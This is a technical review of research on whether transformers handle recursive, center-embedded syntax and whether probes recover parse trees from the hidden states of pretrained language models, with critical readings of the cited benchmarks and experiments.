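Recursion makes a grammar harder even when every string has only one parse tree. A recursive grammar sets no limit on nesting depth, the number of constituents that enclose a token, so it always allows deeper nesting than a finite training set contains. Layered grammars such as cfg3f have a fixed depth, so they can't be used to test how a transformer handles nesting deeper than any it saw in training.

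### Long strings and deep strings

A string can get longer without getting deeper. Both "(a)(a)(a)" and "((((a))))" have nine tokens, but the flat string never has more than one bracket open, while the nested one has four open at once. A parser can process the flat string one group at a time and discard each group once it closes. In the nested string, it has to keep track of all four open brackets.

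English sentences nest in this way when one clause interrupts another. A small grammar for such sentences, with V₁ for verbs like "meowed" and V₂ for verbs like "chased", is

```
S  → NP V₁
NP → the N
NP → the N that NP V₂
```

The last rule produces center embedding, in which a constituent contains another of the same kind with words on both sides of it. Using the rule once gives one level of embedding, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed", and using it twice gives two, as in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". After the word "boy", three nouns still need verbs, and the verbs then come in the opposite order from the nouns. "John believes that Tom said that Harry likes fish" also has clauses inside clauses, but each clause ends where the whole sentence ends, so nothing is left to complete. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that no machine with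 a fixed number of states can handle unlimited center embedding, because it would have to store an unlimited number of unfinished clauses.

People rarely produce deeply center-embedded sentences. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) cites a study of seven European languages that found almost no sentences with three levels of embedding in writing, or with two in speech. Many linguists, following Chomsky, still consider the deeper sentences grammatical and attribute their difficulty to limits on human memory.

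### Why average loss hides failures at depth

*Unraveling Syntax* tests depth with a grammar of nested parentheses:

```
L0 → ( L1 )   (0.7)      L1 → ( L1 )   (0.8)
L0 → L0 L0    (0.3)      L1 → a        (0.2)
```

Every string is a sequence of bracketed groups, each with a single "a" at its center. Each level of brackets contains a further level with probability 0.8, so the average group is five levels deep. 1.4% of groups reach a depth of 20, about one in 56,000 reaches 50, and about one in 2 × 10¹⁹ reaches 200.

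A model can therefore fail completely on deep strings and still have a very low average KL divergence. Suppose it predicts perfectly until more than 30 brackets are open, and from then on gives "(" and "a" equal probability after each opening bracket. Its KL divergence would be about 0.0001 per token, roughly what the best transformers achieved on cfg3b, the easiest of the cfg3 grammars.

The researchers trained a small transformer on this grammar until its loss was very low, then compared its predictions with the true probabilities in two kinds of unlikely context: flat ones that repeated the group "(a)" more and more times, and nested ones that opened more and more brackets one inside another. The error stayed low in the flat contexts but rose with depth in the nested ones, quickly at first and then more slowly, reaching about 0.16 to 0.17 at a depth of 200. If that is a difference in probability,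 the model might be giving another opening bracket a probability of 0.64 when the correct value is 0.8.

The correct next-token distribution, according to the paper, is the same in all of these contexts. (For the flat ones, this is true only if they end with a newly opened bracket. Right after a complete group, the next token is either "(" or the end of the string.)

Putting other material in front of the nested brackets made almost no difference to the error, which depended on the depth of the unfinished part. The researchers tried a row of flat groups, a complete nested group, and an ungrammatical string with misplaced brackets, and the error curves were nearly identical.

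Rarity alone can't explain the contrast between flat and nested contexts. Fifty copies of "(a)" in a row are far less probable than fifty opening brackets, since each group has only a 20% chance of being "(a)". But every part of the flat context resembles training data, whereas fifty open brackets create a nesting depth that almost never occurred in training.

### Representation or training

A network may fail on deep recursion because no choice of weights gives the right answer, or because training doesn't find the weights that do. *Unraveling Syntax* leaves the question open but conjectures that training is the cause. The researchers expect that a two-layer, two-head transformer like theirs could model the grammar correctly with the right weights, at least up to a very great depth. They compare the problem to parity (deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s), which networks can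 represent but often fail to learn.

The conjecture is easy to confirm for the predictions in the test. After any opening bracket in this grammar, the next token is "(" with probability 0.8 and "a" with probability 0.2, whatever the depth. A transformer that used only the last token would make no error on these predictions. The trained network therefore erred because earlier tokens influenced a prediction that should depend only on the last one, not because it failed to remember open brackets.

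Other predictions do require memory. After a closing bracket, the prediction depends on whether any brackets are still open. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a hand-built transformer for brackets nested at most two deep. It pairs each bracket with its nearest partner, marks those pairs as done, and then pairs the rest. This method needs another round for every level, so a fixed number of layers can handle only a fixed depth. An attention head can avoid this limit by counting, which it does by averaging over all earlier tokens. Matched brackets cancel in the average, as in Wen and colleagues' proof, so with one type of bracket the average is zero only when none are open.

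In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) studied whether training can find the counting solution. They trained small transformers on bracket strings of length 8 to 32 to list the possible next tokens at each position, then tested them on strings up to length 256. They used three model sizes, nine ways of encoding position, and five random starting points for each combination. With one type of bracket and no limit on depth, one run out of 135 stayed above 90% accuracy at every length. That model had no position encoding, only a marker at the start of the string. With two types of bracket, no run succeeded.

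This is good support for the conjecture, since the architecture that failed in almost every run can evidently represent a solution. The scoring was strict, though, because one wrong position made the whole string wrong. A model that gets 99.9% of positions right would get only 77% of 256-token strings right.

Altabaa and colleagues also trained and tested four-layer transformers on strings of the same length, which separates depth from length more cleanly. When brackets were nested at most four deep, the transformers learned the task at every length up to 256. Without the depth limit, they learned it only up to length 64. Depth therefore made the task harder to learn even with deep strings in the training data. Length also caused problems, because no model trained on short strings succeeded at length 256, even when depth never exceeded four.

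### Testing beyond the training depth

In an influential early test, Delétang and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of neural network on tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of machine needed to recognize them. Transformers failed to generalize fully on tasks that require more than a finite automaton, but networks with an added stack or tape succeeded on some of them. The test inputs were longer than the training inputs, and longer inputs can also be more deeply nested.

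Zhiyuan He (2025), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, varied length and depth separately. A GPT-2 model learned to evaluate Boolean expressions in postfix notation with at most five operators. Length here is the number of operators, and depth is the number of operations that have to happen one after another. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, where guessing scores 50:

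| Depth | 5 operators | 6 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 57 | 62 | 56 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 54 | 54 | 58 |
| 7 | – | – | 48 | 51 | 52 |

Accuracy's correlation with depth averaged −0.92 when length was held fixed, while its correlation with length averaged only −0.21 when depth was held fixed. The paper concludes that depth is by far a greater challenge than length.

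The table supports a weaker conclusion. At depth 5, which the training data included, two extra operators cut accuracy from 98% to 57%. Length therefore affects accuracy, but the correlation is low because accuracy drops at once and then levels off. Depth also matters in every column, so this model had trouble with both length and depth.

The paper's explanation is that each layer can resolve only one level, so a network with L layers can't go deeper than L. In a six-layer model, the correct answer tended to appear in later layers for deeper expressions, and adding an operator in parallel left the pattern nearly unchanged. But models with four and eight layers differed by less than one percentage point at every depth up to 10. If the number of layers were the main limit, doubling it should have helped. The result fits better with the models having learned a procedure that works only at the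 depths they were trained on.

Several newer systems reach greater depths by running the same operation repeatedly. A looped transformer in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), trained on Boolean expressions of depth 1 to 8, was still more than 90% accurate at depth 14. Its accuracy rose gradually with the number of repetitions, and running it for up to 24 steps did not reduce accuracy.

Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, trained a transformer with only 280 parameters to evaluate nested expressions exactly. Its position encoding keeps a running count of open brackets in both directions and uses the count to find the most deeply nested parts. The network evaluates all these parts at once, replaces each with its value, and repeats. In "((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0))", the first round turns both inner expressions into 1, and the next round evaluates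 1 AND 1. An expression of depth d takes d rounds. After training on expressions of depth 1 and 2, the network generalized perfectly to longer and deeper ones. The same design worked for modular arithmetic and ListOps, a benchmark of nested operations on lists.

Much of that solution was built into the architecture before training. The design also requires brackets around every operation, so the network never has to work out where a constituent starts or ends. Finding those boundaries was the hard part of cfg3f, which, like English, has no such brackets. Still, Ito and colleagues show that a network can learn from very shallow examples if its architecture makes one step of the procedure reusable.

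The choice of training examples also affects how well a model handles nesting. A model in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) learned to recognize valid arithmetic expressions and stayed 100% accurate on strings of 1,000 tokens, more than 80 times the training length. Yet it failed on purely nested expressions as shallow as depth 2, which were rare in its training data. When expressions of depth 2 to 4 made up about 30% of the training set, the same architecture handled pure nesting up to depth 10. However, improving its ability to handle either deep nesting or long strings weakened the other. This model works through local interaction, so the exact trade-off may not apply to transformers, whose attention can connect distant tokens directly.

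### Center embedding in pretrained models

Pretrained language models are trained on a great deal of English but very few sentences with deeply embedded clauses. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four sizes of GPT-2 on subject–verb agreement. In "The keys that the man holds are", the model should give a higher probability to "holds" than to "hold", and to "are" than to "is". The largest model was almost perfect on such sentences.

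The researchers then inserted three words, such as "near the cabinets" in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are". When "man" was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural, all the models preferred the wrong form, "hold", more than half the time. Agreement between "keys" and "are" stayed above chance, even though those words are further apart than "man" and "holds", so distance wasn't the main problem.

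The title makes the result sound broader than it is. The transformers fell below chance in only one combination of singular and plural nouns, and the sentences had only one level of embedding. The models also made more errors with singular subjects in general, so a preference for plural verbs may have contributed. The comparison with humans relies on an earlier experiment by the same group, in which people did better than chance, but that experiment was in Italian.

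Lampinen replied that a fair comparison would give the models instructions and examples like those human subjects get. People also need practice, since according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Lampinen found that even those already trained on the task did little better than guessing on their first few difficult sentences.

In Hardt's experiments, GPT-4 answered questions about center-embedded sentences much more accurately when given examples. It read sentences such as "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy" and answered questions like "Who hit who?" about the innermost clause. At four levels of embedding, it got 19.5% right with no examples and 84.5% with five. Questions about the next clause out were harder, with accuracy at the same depth of zero without examples, 41% with five, and 84% with 25.

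These results don't show that GPT-4 parsed the sentences, because the examples always had the same number of levels as the test sentence and each test asked about a verb in the same place. At four levels, the correct answer is always the fifth noun, the verb, and the fourth noun for the innermost clause, and the fourth noun, the verb, and the third noun for the next clause out. A model could learn this pattern from the examples without matching any nouns to verbs. Hardt tried to block such shortcuts by making some noun phrases longer, but this only prevents a model from finding the answer by counting words, not by counting nouns. Examples with one or two levels, followed by a test sentence with four, would have been a better test of recursion.

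In a separate test, GPT-4 had to judge whether sentences were grammatical when some of them lacked a verb. People often fail to notice the missing verb in a sentence like "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack". With five or fewer examples, GPT-4 did no better than chance, but with ten it did well above chance at two, three and four levels of embedding.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested sentences with up to six levels of center embedding to check whether models rely on meaning. Their benchmark, CenterBench, has 360 sentences. Half describe plausible events, and the other half pair each noun with a verb that suits a different noun, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that followed only the syntax should do equally well on both halves.

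Without extended reasoning, the average accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 fell from about 80% at level 1 to between 24% and 52% at level 6, depending on the model. Plausibility made little difference at levels 1 and 2, but from level 3 on the models did better on plausible sentences, and the gap grew to more than nine percentage points by level 6. The models seem to rely more on what usually happens in the world as the syntax gets harder to follow.

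Plausibility may not be the only cause of the gap. The implausible sentences use different nouns and some awkward verb sequences, such as "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared", which would be difficult even if the events made sense. The gap also varied with the question, at 27.6 points when the question was what someone did but only 1.8 points for questions such as "What did the entity that was startled do?"

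The human results are too few for a comparison. Three volunteers answered six questions about each of eight sentences. On plausible sentences, their accuracy was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at levels 1 to 4. Each figure comes from 18 answers about one sentence, so the rise at level 4 may be due more to that sentence than to how people parse.

### The effect of stepwise reasoning

Extended reasoning lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. In principle this removes the limit that a fixed number of layers places on how many steps must run in sequence. Madhusudan and colleagues tested all three models with reasoning as well. The table shows Claude's accuracy, in percent, on simple questions about who did what:

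| Level | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 99.5 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

When implausible sentences went from one level of embedding to six, Claude's score fell by 52 points without reasoning but only 7 with it. Reasoning also nearly eliminated the difference in scores between plausible and implausible sentences, although it helped Gemini and DeepSeek more on the plausible ones.

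At level 6, Claude still got only about 60% of the hardest questions right. These ask about chains of cause and effect, such as which events led to a character's action. Even at level 1 and with reasoning, it scored 73% on plausible sentences and 58% on implausible ones, so much of the difficulty does not come from depth. The written reasoning sometimes went wrong, as when Gemini chose "cycled around" as the verb for "bicycle" because it made sense, although the syntax required "orbited".

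*Unraveling Syntax* includes a much smaller test with arithmetic. GPT-5.1 Instant, which answers without extended reasoning, solved all five long, shallow expressions, each a sum of 50 short ones. It solved two of the five expressions nested seven deep. GPT-5.1 Thinking solved all of them in three to four minutes each, but the researchers note that it may have used a calculator.

Ten expressions are too few to establish much, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 with stronger models. The deep expressions also involved harder arithmetic. The paper's shallow example evaluates to 707449/1260, while the result of its deep example has a denominator of 448,320,600. A model could follow the nesting perfectly and still make arithmetic errors with such large denominators. Boolean expressions would avoid this problem because every intermediate result is 0 or 1.

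The effect of reasoning was less clear in the 2026 tests by Altabaa and colleagues. None of the five pretrained models they tested could handle the bracket tasks at length 128 without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the other tasks at that length but still failed on brackets. They suspect this failure was due to the answer format, which required a list of the possible next tokens at every position. No one appears to have published a center-embedding test of the leading models of late 2026.

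Some kinds of reasoning are also nested. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) shows that a search with backtracking has the same structure as a string of brackets, where each step into a branch corresponds to an opening bracket and each return from it to the matching closing bracket. A model that explores many options inside other options therefore has to track its place in the search, much as a parser tracks unfinished clauses.

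## Parse structure in models trained on natural language

Models such as BERT and Llama learn from text that no known grammar generated, so researchers have no true parse to compare with the models' hidden states. They use trees drawn by linguists instead, and simple probes recover much of those trees. Researchers mainly disagree about whether the probes detect syntax or meaning that correlates with it.

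### Distances between words

Many probes of pretrained models target dependency trees, which link pairs of words instead of grouping words into constituents. In "the dog chased cats", links join "the" to "dog", "dog" to "chased" and "cats" to "chased". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "the" and "cats" are three links apart.

The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, looks for these distances in the hidden states. It learns a single matrix B, chosen so that for words i and j with hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ

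‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

A standard procedure builds a tree for a new sentence by connecting all the words with the links that have the smallest total distance. The distance is squared so that any tree can fit exactly. If each link has length 1 and its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, then "the" and "cats", which are three links apart, have a squared distance of 3 by Pythagoras's theorem.

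Hewitt and Manning probed models that see context on both sides. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) applied the same probe to GPT-2, a causal model. The largest GPT-2 matched BERT-base, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and true distances.

The structural probe can't be used to distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat", because the distances between words are the same in both parse trees. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) introduced a polar probe that also uses direction. Like the structural probe, it is a single matrix, but it is also trained to make links of the same type, such as subject and verb, point the same way and links of different types perpendicular. Two links of the same type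 were more closely aligned than two of different types in 95% of comparisons, compared with 74% for the structural probe and 50%, or chance, for a polar probe trained on a random network.

The polar probe correctly identified the partner, direction and type of 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2 and 60.6% in Mistral. Llama-2 and Mistral are causal models with seven billion parameters each, about twenty times as many as BERT-large. BERT-large probably did better because it uses context on both sides of a word.

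The polar code can only approximate a tree in which a word has two dependents of the same type, because distance and direction can't both be exact. In "big red dog", both adjectives have the same kind of link to "dog". If each has to be one step from "dog" in the same direction, they end up at the same point, and the distance between them is zero instead of two.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested nested sentences such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". The words of the main clause kept nearly the same arrangement with or without the inserted material. In a causal model, the hidden state of "book" can't depend on later words, so only the stable positions of "fascinates" and "teacher", which come after the inserted material, are informative.

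### Constituents

Constituency trees are closer to the parse trees of the artificial grammars. Vilares and colleagues turned the recovery of such trees into a labeling task in 2020. Like the tree probe that Zhao and colleagues later based on it, their probe predicts the change in depth from one pair of neighboring words to the next. It also names the smallest constituent that contains each pair. In "I prefer a morning flight", the labels are S, VP, NP and NP. The depth increases by one at the second and third pairs and stays the same at the fourth. (A third label covers constituents of a single word.)

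With this method, a linear probe on BERT reached a labeled F1 of 78.2. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, got 80.4 for BERT and 82.6 for RoBERTa, compared with 51.4 for a BERT with random weights. The gain over Vilares and colleagues is little evidence about BERT itself, because the newer probe used both words of each pair and several layers instead of one.

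The trees from RoBERTa were quite different from those of XLNet, another pretrained model. Two probes trained separately on RoBERTa gave trees that agreed with an F1 of 96.3, so noise in the probe alone doesn't explain the difference. Two models can therefore match the linguists' trees about equally well while encoding somewhat different structures.

Such disagreements are hard to interpret because a treebank label is an analysis that depends on the linguist's theory, whereas a label in cfg3f is the symbol that generated the tokens. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) cites a comparison in which BERT and ELMo scored better on one dependency scheme than on another in most languages. Dependency trees also contain fewer word groups than constituency trees. Arps and colleagues found that 97% of the word groups in the Penn Treebank's dependency trees also appear in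 its constituency trees, but only 54% of those in the constituency trees appear in the dependency trees.

The probes also differ in what they predict. Allen-Zhu and Li's probe predicted a token's ancestor at every level of the tree. English parse trees have no fixed levels, so probes for them make predictions about pairs of words. The scores of 82.6 on RoBERTa and 93.5 on cfg3f therefore measure different things.

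### Syntax or meaning

A reader who knew nothing of English word order could still guess the subject of "the dog buried the bone" from the meanings of the words. A probe could also use those meanings if hidden states encode them. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested this in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* They took English test sentences with known dependency trees and replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented but plausible English words, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Each invented word had the right part of speech and ending, so the tree stayed the same.

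Two probes were trained on normal sentences and tested on nonsense sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. One was the structural probe, and the other was a perceptron probe, which learns distances that produce the correct tree even if the distances themselves are inaccurate. On the nonsense sentences, the perceptron probe's share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, but BERT still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points.

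The structural probe did worse. One baseline ignores the words and always predicts the most common tree for each sentence length. BERT's correlation with the true distances was higher than this baseline's by 0.078 on normal sentences and 0.037 on nonsense sentences. RoBERTa's lead shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2's correlation fell to 0.580 on nonsense sentences, just below the 0.584 that comes from linking every word to its neighbor.

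Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that these probes rely partly on meaning, but they explicitly draw no conclusion about what BERT knows. That caution is right, because invented words remove more than meaning. They are also new to the model, and they don't show whether a verb takes an object, which is part of syntax. Maudslay and Cotterell think a fairer test would also train the probe on nonsense.

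In 2022, Arps and colleagues made nonsense text out of real words by replacing two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with others that occur elsewhere in the same grammatical surroundings. They used probes on RoBERTa to name the smallest constituent that contains two given words. Accuracy was 84.4% when the probe was trained and tested on normal text, and 73.7% when it was trained and tested on nonsense. But RoBERTa's lead over a random network was nearly the same, at 26.5 points on normal text and 25.2 on nonsense.

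Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, refined the method and extended it to five languages. They replaced only content words, chose replacements that take the same kinds of dependents, and added rules for each language, for example to turn "an" into "a" where necessary. Annotators judged 78% of the English nonsense sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method that ignored dependency links. The researchers trained probes on normal text and measured the share of words with the correct link and label, in percent:

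| Language | Multilingual BERT, normal text | Points lost on nonsense | mGPT, normal text | Points lost on nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.9 | 4.1 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| German | 80.2 | 4.0 | 79.9 | 8.1 |
| French | 70.4 | 4.3 | 64.0 | 6.7 |
| Russian | 69.2 | 3.1 | 69.6 | 6.0 |
| Arabic | 55.5 | 8.3 | 53.4 | 13.5 |

In English, these losses are much smaller than the 15.4-point drop that Maudslay and Cotterell found for that language. The models and probes differ, but unfamiliar words may well have caused much of the earlier drop. Some of the remaining loss could come from nonsense sentences that aren't quite grammatical. In every language, the causal model mGPT lost more than the masked model, and both lost more on finding a word's partner than on naming the type of link. A causal model often can't see a word's partner because it comes later in the sentence, so meaning may help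 that model more in guessing it.

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, found the same geometry for relations that are not syntactic. They described family trees, metro maps and the positions of objects to Llama 3.1 in shuffled sentences, then listed the people or things again and probed the hidden states of that list. Distances in the probe's space correlated with the true distances at about 0.8, and directions correlated with the type of relation. Both correlations were near zero in a randomly initialized network.

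One test domain involved people who follow or help each other. The descriptions included both actives such as "the pilot follows the teacher" and passives such as "the farmer is helped by the teacher", where the grammatical subject is not the one who acts. The probe had to find who did what to whom, whichever noun was the subject. In most English sentences the subject is also the one who acts, so a polar probe trained on ordinary treebank sentences could be detecting either. Testing it on passives would help show which.

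Text from a PCFG avoids the problem altogether. Each word depends on the rest of the sentence only through the nonterminal above it, so any information about how words are related is information about the tree. This is a cleaner separation than nonsense sentences offer, because the language model itself never learns any meanings. Zhao and colleagues' probes still recovered trees from such a model, even on real sentences. Their result proves that a masked model can learn tree structure without help from meaning. A model trained on English has that help, and may use it. (Their F1 scores ignore labels, so they can't be set beside the 82.6 for RoBERTa.)

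### Methods without a trained probe

A probe finds what its designers trained it to find. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, instead tested how closely a transformer's computation resembles a tree, without choosing the tree in advance. If a network builds sentences from the bottom up, its representation of "red apples" should be much the same in any sentence. Their method measures this in four steps:

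1. Run the network on the whole sentence and average the hidden states of the words in a span.
2. Run it again while blocking attention from the span to the words outside it, and average again.
3. Take the distance between the two averages as a measure of how much the span depends on its context.
4. Enter these distances in a chart and look for the tree whose constituents depend least on context.

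The network's score is the difference between this tree's total distance and that of an average random tree. Murty and colleagues trained eight small transformers from scratch to convert sentences or commands into an output such as a logical formula. Seven became more tree-like during training. The trees moved toward the correct ones on the two datasets with artificial inputs, which were generated sentences or nested commands, but not on the third, which consists of people's questions about US geography.

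Training on masked words gave weaker results. Only two of five networks became more tree-like, and no network's trees came to match the true syntax. Murty and colleagues suggest that the datasets were too small. Another possible reason is that predicting masked words requires outside probabilities, which depend on context by definition. A masked model of Grammar A should represent "a b" as an X in "a b c" and as a Y in "a b d". A network could therefore parse well and still get a low score.

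The method isn't fully unsupervised either. It blocks attention only from a certain layer onward, and for the networks trained to produce outputs, Murty and colleagues chose that layer by how well the resulting trees matched the correct ones. They did not test pretrained language models, so their results don't show that BERT or Llama computes in a tree-like way.

Parse structure can also be inferred from a model's behavior. *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (2024) describes a task in which people and ChatGPT see an example of words deleted from a sentence and then delete words from a new one. The deleted strings can be used to reconstruct a sentence's whole constituency tree, which the experimenters did for 60 sentences with ChatGPT. The test doesn't examine hidden states, so it can be run without access to them but can't show how the model arrives at its answer.

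### Editing a parse in progress

A causal model has to parse a sentence before seeing all of it. Psychologists use garden-path sentences, which lead the reader toward one analysis and then require another, to study how people do this. In "Even though the band left the party went on", most readers first take "the party" to be what the band left. When they reach "went", they have to reinterpret it as the subject of a new clause. Grammar A has the same kind of local ambiguity.

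Eisape and colleagues found that the parse recovered from GPT-2's hidden states can change when the model reads "went", even though the hidden state of "party" can't. Up to "party", the structural probe links "party" to "left". The hidden state of "went" is between the hidden states of those two words, and closer to "party" than "left" is, so the tree-building procedure replaces the old link with new ones.

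The structural probe only works with complete trees, so Eisape and colleagues designed three probes that follow a parser step by step. The parser keeps a stack of unfinished pieces. At each step it either links the top two pieces, in one direction or the other, or moves on to the next word, and the probe predicts which it will do. The best of the three was a small neural network whose only input was the hidden states of the main words in the top two pieces.

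They then changed GPT-2's hidden states in small steps until the probe favored one of the two analyses. If GPT-2 uses the information that the probe reads, its predictions should shift toward continuations that fit that analysis. They did, in several layers of both the smallest and the largest GPT-2. The largest effect was at layer 2 of the small model, where the log probability of a continuation like "went on" rose by 3 nats on average, a factor of about 20. (The paper says eightfold, which would be 3 bits.)

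This was early evidence, though not strong, that parse information affects the predictions of a pretrained causal model. Eisape and colleagues call the effects small in absolute terms, and edits based on the other two probes did not have the expected effect. The effects of the successful probe's edits were also harder to interpret on continuations that fit both analyses or neither, so the edits may have changed more than the parse.

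### Keeping two readings open

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that determine which reading of an ambiguous sentence it favors. They mainly studied Pythia-70m, a very small causal model, and used sparse autoencoders to split its hidden states into features. For "After the politician signed the bill", they measured which features made the model favor a comma (the politician signed the bill) or "was" (the bill belongs to the next clause).

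Most of the features detected particular words. Even a detector for "the" had an effect, although "the" fits both readings equally well. In the later layers, some features matched grammatical categories. For example, one was active on objects and another wherever a subordinate clause could end.

The researchers then set these features by hand, turning on the subject features at "bill", turning off the object features, and moving the end of the clause from "bill" back to "signed". The model then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The opposite intervention worked on sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", changing the model's prediction from "was" to a full stop.

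Without intervention, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average, so features for both readings must have been active together in at least some sentences. A separate probe, similar to Eisape and colleagues', also gave both readings a moderate probability. Any good causal model has to allow for both continuations, but Hanna and Mueller add evidence that the model represents the two readings with distinct internal features, not only as different next-word probabilities.

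It is less clear that these features work like entries in a chart. The interventions raised one reading and suppressed the other at the same time, so they don't show what happens when a single reading is removed. A "subject" feature on the last noun might also do little more than predict that a verb comes next. And together, the features explain the model's preference poorly. On a scale where 1 means the features alone reproduce the preference, they scored 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for the other.

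After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", people often still give the rejected reading, that the boy fed the chicken, although someone fed it to him. Gemma-2-2b, a larger model, answered questions about two types of garden-path sentence with 71% and 83% accuracy. But the features it used to answer had almost no overlap with those it used to predict the next word, and changing the next-word features had little effect on its answers. Many of the features that most influenced the answers just promoted "Yes" or "No". Parse information can thus affect one task and be nearly irrelevant to another in the same model.

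### The two settings compared

Artificial grammars and natural language differ in almost every respect that affects these experiments:

| | Artificial grammars | Pretrained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 3 per level in cfg3f, 16 in all | 28 constituent labels or 36 types of dependency link |
| String length | median of 247 tokens in cfg3f | about 15 words in the web text used for the polar probe, 25 in the Penn Treebank |
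| Ambiguity | set by the designer; severe but local in cfg3f | local and global; usually milder, except in sentences chosen for it |
| Help from meaning | none | some; probes lose 3 to 14 points on grammatical nonsense |
| True probabilities | known exactly | unknown |
| Causal evidence | good for some tasks, such as bracket matching; none for the nonterminals of cfg3f | edits to parse features change the next word in small models |

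The first two rows have opposite implications. English has more categories, which makes accidental matches rarer, by the same reasoning as for cfg3e2, and its sentences are short. Even a tiny transformer learned the Penn Treebank grammar. A probe's success on English trees is therefore not evidence that the model could handle the long, ambiguous strings of cfg3f. English has hard cases too, as failures on deeply center-embedded sentences show.

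Some similarities between models trained on synthetic grammars and models trained on natural language have been measured in both. Linear probes recover tree structure better from trained networks than from random ones, whether the data is cfg3f, PCFG text or English. Causal models also give weight to more than one analysis of an ambiguous prefix. The evidence in Parley's grammar experiment was a loss that matched the average over two readings. For Pythia, the evidence comes from feature activity, and there were no exact probabilities to check it against.

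The layer-by-layer pattern in models trained on natural language only partly matches the pattern in models trained on synthetic grammars. In Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic-grammar models, larger constituents became readable in later layers. In BERT and RoBERTa, the middle layers score highest for syntax, and scores fall toward the last layers. Arps and colleagues attribute this drop to the last layers being shaped more by word prediction.

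The claim that pretrained models parse with the same algorithm as models trained on grammars still rests on analogy. None of the experiments on pretrained models described here measured inside or outside probabilities, or tested whether larger constituents are computed from stored smaller ones. The clause-end feature in Pythia resembles the boundary information that Allen-Zhu and Li found at the ends of constituents, but no one has shown that the two serve the same function. Parley and colleagues' comparison of a string from their random grammar with a garden-path sentence is also loose. As they note, the string has two complete parses, but the wrong reading of the English sentence never covers all of it.

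The two kinds of experiment have complementary strengths. Hanna and Mueller could change a model's reading of a sentence but could not calculate how much its prediction should change. In a model trained on a PCFG with garden-path strings, that amount could be calculated exactly. The work on pretrained models also needs newer models, because the most recent one whose hidden states these papers examine, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024.
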